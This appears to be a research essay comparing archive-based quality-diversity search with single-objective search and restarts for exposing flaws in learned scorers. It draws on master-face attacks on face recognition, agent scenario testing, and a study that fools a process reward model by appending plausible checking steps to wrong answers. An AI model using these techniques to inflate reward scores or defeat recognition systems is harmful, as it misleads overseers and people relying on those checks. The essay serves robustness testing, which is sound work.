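A simple model shows how an archive accumulates overrated outputs. If a search evaluates 10,000 equally good outputs, and the scorer's errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring output is overrated by about 3.85 on average. If the same outputs are sorted into 100 cells of 100, the highest-scoring output in each cell is overrated by only about 2.51 on average, but the archive keeps 100 of them. These include the most overrated output of all, because it has the highest score in its cell.

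This model favours the archive in two ways. It gives both methods the same outputs, but a real single-objective search concentrates its evaluations where scores are high. If nearby latent vectors have similar errors, that search can reach errors well above 3.85. The model also treats every overrated output as a separate mistake, but one systematic flaw may affect many outputs.

Suppose a systematic flaw adds 6 to the score of the 1% of outputs that contain a certain texture. A cell with 100 outputs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one of them, so outputs with the texture will win about 63 of the 100 cells.

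Suppose a second flaw affects a different 1% of the outputs and adds 4 to their score. The highest-scoring output will almost certainly have the texture, so a search that returns only that output will miss the second flaw. In the archive, about 23 cells will receive outputs with the second flaw but none with the texture (0.99¹⁰⁰ − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 23%), and most of those cells will keep an output with the second flaw. If each flaw affected 10% of the outputs, however, nearly every cell would receive outputs of both kinds and keep one with the texture, so the weaker flaw could almost disappear from the archive.

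### What restarts can find

After reaching one optimum, a single-objective search can restart from a new random latent vector and may find a different flaw. If each run independently finds a given flaw with probability p, at least one of r runs finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

Suppose a scorer has four flaws and every run ends at one of them:

| Chance per run | Chance in 10 runs | Chance in 20 runs |
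|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 99% |
| 0.08 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 33% |
| Expected number of flaws found | 2.64 | 3.13 |

Ten runs find 2.64 different flaws on average, while a single run finds one. Comparing an archive with a single run would therefore overstate the archive's advantage. Each additional restart helps less, because most lead back to the common flaws. A 90% chance of finding the rarest flaw would require 114 runs. With a fixed number of evaluations, more restarts also mean shorter runs, which may end before they reach any flaw.

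In this example, the number of flaws the archive shows depends on which flaw scores highest in each cell. If each flaw scores highest in at least one cell, and the search reaches it there, the archive will show all four. If the most common flaw scores highest in every cell, the archive will show only that one. The average from ten restarts lies between these two results, so neither method is better in general.

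### When an archive does better or worse

An archive has the clearest advantage when its measures separate the causes of failure. Suppose a classifier that looks for glasses fails on wide faces and in dim light. If the measures are face width and brightness, narrow faces in dim light fail only because of the light, and wide faces in bright light fail only because of their width. The two weaknesses then appear in different parts of the archive. If the measures were age and hair length instead, both weaknesses could occur in every cell, and the archive would mostly show the one with the higher scores.

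A user must already know a lot about the causes to know which measures separate them. Several smaller searches with different measures may therefore be safer than one large search, although each has fewer evaluations.

An archive can also help when most single-objective runs get stuck at the same local optimum. In an appendix, Bendib and colleagues compared CMA-ME with CMA-ES in the latent space of their pretrained robot policy. CMA-ME found a higher maximum score, which they attribute to escaping local optima. CMA-ME also found the best single player in the Hearthstone test. A search that escapes local optima can reach flaws in the scorer that other searches miss, but the robot comparison did not count such flaws. It also used a single CMA-ES optimizer, so CMA-ES might have matched CMA-ME's score with restarts.

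An archive does worse than single-objective search when a flaw takes many steps to exploit. With 10,000 evaluations and 100 cells, each cell gets about 100 evaluations on average. Elites can help neighbouring cells, but a single-objective run with 1,000 evaluations can still refine one solution for much longer.

### Successive runs that target what earlier runs missed

The strongest single-objective alternative changes the objective after each run so that it no longer rewards flaws already found. In the example with four flaws, four such runs would find them all, because each run would have to end at a new flaw. This method requires a program that can recognize when a new output exploits a known flaw, which is usually difficult.

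Face recognition offers a convenient substitute, because a program can stop counting people who already match. A master face is an image that a face recognition model matches to many different people, much like the evolved fingerprints in DeepMasterPrints. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) describes the single-optimum version, in which CMA-ES searches StyleGAN's latent space for a face with a high average match score on two recognition systems and returns the best face from the whole run.

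In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) evolved sets of nine faces for LFW, a dataset with 5,749 people. Each new face earned credit only for people whom the earlier faces had not matched, as in one of the fingerprint searches by Charity and colleagues.

For comparison, the people were divided into nine groups with similar facial features, and one face was evolved for each group. This resembles an archive with nine fixed cells, except that the separate searches can't use each other's elites. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) added three newer recognition models and RFW, a more racially diverse dataset.

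The table shows the share of people who matched at least one of the nine faces. Both methods used LM-MA-ES, a variant of CMA-ES for searches with many dimensions. The LFW figures are for the people used in the search, and the RFW figures are for 1,559 other people.

| Recognition model | LFW, fixed groups | LFW, successive runs | RFW, fixed groups | RFW, successive runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 51.4% | 63.2% | 81.6% | 79.6% |
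| FaceNet | 40.2% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 67.3% |
| SphereFace | 39.8% | 43.1% | 59.5% | 69.3% |
| MagFace | 5.3% | 8.4% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 4.9% | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 3.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 6.8% |

Successive runs matched more people in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except Dlib on RFW. The two ElasticFace differences on RFW were only about four people each. The high RFW figures for the three older models should also be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers used a looser threshold there. At a false acceptance rate of 4%, nine independent comparisons would match about 31% of people by chance.

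Fixed groups probably did worse because some of them are hard to cover with a realistic face. With Dlib, the centres of the nine groups were close enough to match 92% of people in LFW, but these centres are lists of facial features, not images. When Shmelkin and colleagues trained a network to turn the centres into images, Dlib detected a face in only two of the nine, and the best image matched about 2% of people. Successive runs avoid this problem because each run can target whichever remaining people are easiest to match. A quality-diversity archive also has this problem when its grid includes cells that the generator can't reach.

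The number of people matched does not show how many weaknesses the recognition model has. The faces tended to look old, which Shmelkin and colleagues attribute partly to older white men in LFW varying less than younger ones. Later faces covered other ages and ethnicities because the people left to match were different. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* that such faces exploit regions where a recognition model separates people poorly. Nine faces might therefore reveal nine such regions, or one general failure to tell people apart. Retraining the model on more photographs of older men and testing the nine faces again would help distinguish these possibilities.

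Terhörst and colleagues also tested published master faces on six newer recognition models that the search had not targeted. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a face matched 0.01% to 0.31% of people on average, compared with 17% to 22% for the best faces on the models they had evolved against. They concluded that the newer models had no significant vulnerability to faces optimized for other models.

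But Friedlander and colleagues later evolved faces directly against three of those six models, and nine faces matched between 6% and 8% of people in LFW. Nine independent comparisons at the same false match rate would match about 0.9%. The newer models had weaknesses that the older faces did not reveal. A failure that doesn't transfer to a second model is good evidence of an error in the first, but it doesn't show that the second is safe.

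### A fair test

A fair comparison could work like this:

1. Choose a generator and a learned scorer. Ideally, train the scorer with several known flaws, for example by adding irrelevant marks to some of its training images, so that the correct number of weaknesses is known.
2. Give every method the same number of evaluations, including those for its initial outputs. If one method uses gradients, give them equal computing time instead. Spend the same effort on tuning each method.
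3. Run quality-diversity search, single-objective search with restarts, and successive runs that target what earlier ones missed. Add random sampling and a search for novelty alone as controls.
4. Save every output. Sort the outputs of all the methods into the same grid afterwards, and select the same number from each method for checking.
5. Use people or an independent scorer to confirm that each selected output is valid and that its score is wrong. Discard copies of failures that were known before the search.
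6. Group the confirmed errors by cause, without using the search's measures. The people who do this shouldn't know which method produced each output.
7. Repeat the test with at least ten random seeds, and plot the number of causes found against the number of evaluations.

The way the algorithms are tuned can decide the result of the comparison. In the Mario study, Fontaine and colleagues tuned every algorithm, including CMA-ES, for coverage of the tile grid. That is reasonable when comparing coverage, but it would handicap a single-objective search meant to find high scores. In a test of weaknesses, the algorithms should be tuned to maximize the number of confirmed causes, measured on a different scorer from the one in the final comparison.

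The two controls show which part of the search is responsible for a gain. In Mazouni and colleagues' spacecraft test, a search for novelty alone found failures in 138% more cells than random testing, and MAP-Elites found them in 189% more, so much of MAP-Elites' advantage did not require an objective. But the novelty search was less reliable. On a simulated taxi task, it found 23% fewer failures than random testing, while MAP-Elites found up to 12% more.

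Step 4 matters because an archive may offer hundreds of elites, while a single-objective run normally returns one output and discards the rest. Some discarded outputs may show other weaknesses. Sorting all the run's outputs into the grid, as Fontaine and colleagues did with the CMA-ES scenes, includes those weaknesses in the comparison. Weaknesses in the same cell can have different causes, so it also helps to check a few high-scoring outputs from each cell, not just the elite.

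A large share of the failures a search finds can be ones that were already known. In *DreamTest*'s road-driving test, a genetic algorithm started from failures recorded during the agent's training. It found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 proposed tests, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of recorded ones.

Grouping failures by cause is the hardest step. Clustering can help, but the result depends on the number of clusters. *DreamTest* counted failure types with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. Among methods that rank random candidates on the driving task, several rivals covered more types than the new method when the clusters were few and broad, but the new method was ahead when they were many and narrow. A comparison using only one number of clusters could therefore have favoured either side. The paper also warns that clusters are only a stand-in for root causes.

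A more direct method is to fix one suspected cause and see which failures disappear. Shihab and Afrin did something close to this with their process reward model, which scored a solution by averaging the scores of its steps. They searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score, and found 44. When they repeated the search using the lowest step score instead of the average, they found only one. This suggests that nearly all the errors depended on averaging.

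The fix was less complete on harder problems, where it reduced the number of errors from 41 to 19, although the largest increase in score fell from 0.232 to 0.020. A fix may therefore make a weakness milder without removing it, so a fair test should count only errors above a minimum size.

Researchers have tried most parts of this test separately. The classifier tests by Maryam and colleagues combine latent variable evolution with human checks, but each run stops at the first misclassification, so it finds at most one weakness per starting image. Continuing these runs, repeating them with an archive and the same number of evaluations, and grouping the confirmed errors by cause would directly compare the two methods on image classifiers.

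### The closest test of a learned scorer

The closest existing experiment, by Shihab and Afrin, compares both kinds of search on a learned scorer, but it edits text rather than searching a latent space. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five edit sizes, and each method had 45 evaluations per problem. The table shows the share of cells with a successful attack and the largest score increase on each problem, averaged over all problems.

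| Method | Cells with a successful attack | Average largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 0.021 |
| Random edits | 40% | 0.022 |
| Trying every cell | 48% | 0.024 |
| Single-objective search | 18% | 0.009 |

Single-objective search did worst by both measures. It found smaller score increases than random edits, although it was designed to find large ones, so it probably got stuck early. MAP-Elites did no better than random edits, and trying every cell did slightly better. With only 25 cells and 45 evaluations, there was little need for a sophisticated search. The experiment supports trying varied attacks, but it doesn't show that an archive is needed to produce them.

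It also doesn't show that the varied attacks exposed more weaknesses. Most of the successful attacks added plausible checking steps after a wrong answer. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and an attack adds m steps with an average score of u, the overall score changes by

m/(k + m) × (u − r).

For example, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the overall score from 0.6 to 0.75, even though the wrong answer is still there. Adding steps can't raise the lowest step score, which explains why the other scoring rule worked so well.

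A control experiment points to the same cause. Shihab and Afrin replaced the deceptive edits with five simpler ones, each of which also made the final answer wrong. All 47 successful attacks came from the two edits that added harmless text, and none from the three that removed a step, changed a number or swapped arithmetic operations. Several types of edit in the main experiment also add text, so attacks in different cells could easily share this cause. The archive's 40% may therefore represent little more than one weakness, which the single-objective search may also have found, but in fewer cells.

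### Tests that count types of failure

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) comes closer to counting weaknesses, but in trained agents rather than in the learned scorer. A small network predicts how likely an agent is to fail in a scenario, and a genetic algorithm searches for scenarios with high predicted risk. The diverse version also rewards distance from the scenarios that earlier runs selected, so it is closer to successive runs than to MAP-Elites. It searches the scenario settings directly.

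The researchers ran the selected scenarios in a simulator and clustered the failures by the agent's movements. The table gives the median number of failure types over 50 runs.

| Agent | Single objective | With diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 5 | 7 |
| Driving on a track | 3 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid robot | 1 | 1 |

In the parking task, the diverse search found fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5) but more types of failure. This is what we would expect if diversity exposes more weaknesses.

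However, the result depends on how the program chose its final scenarios. Each run of the diverse search ends with a set of scenarios that trade predicted risk against diversity, and the figures in the table come from picking a compromise between the two. When Bartlett and colleagues instead picked the scenario with the highest predicted risk, the parking result fell from 7 types to 4, below that of the single-objective search. The same change made little difference on the driving task. So rewarding diversity during the search may achieve little if the final selection is based only on risk.

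*DreamTest* retested the diverse method on parking, excluding exact copies of known failures. From 50 scenarios, the method found an average of 5.7 new failures, compared with 5.4 for a single-objective genetic algorithm with the same kind of predictor. Averaging ten predictors raised the single-objective result to 11.2, so a better predictor made a much bigger difference than the diversity reward. These figures are counts of new failures, not of failure types, so they don't contradict the earlier result that the diverse method found more types.

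Other comparisons are less relevant. The red-teaming studies count failing cells or successful prompts, and either count can rise without the search finding a new weakness. Nguyen and colleagues reportedly got similar results when they evolved fooling images for one class at a time, but they did not count the causes of failure.

There is stronger evidence that single-objective evolution can settle on one weakness than that an archive is the best remedy. On the driving task in *DreamTest*, a genetic algorithm guided by the new predictor found an average of 1.1 types of new failure per run, while taking the top 50 of 3,000 random candidates, ranked by the same predictor, found 4.8. But on parking, the genetic algorithm found more new failures than ranking did, 10.1 compared with 6.6. Ranking random candidates is worth trying before building an archive because it takes little effort and needs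 no measures.
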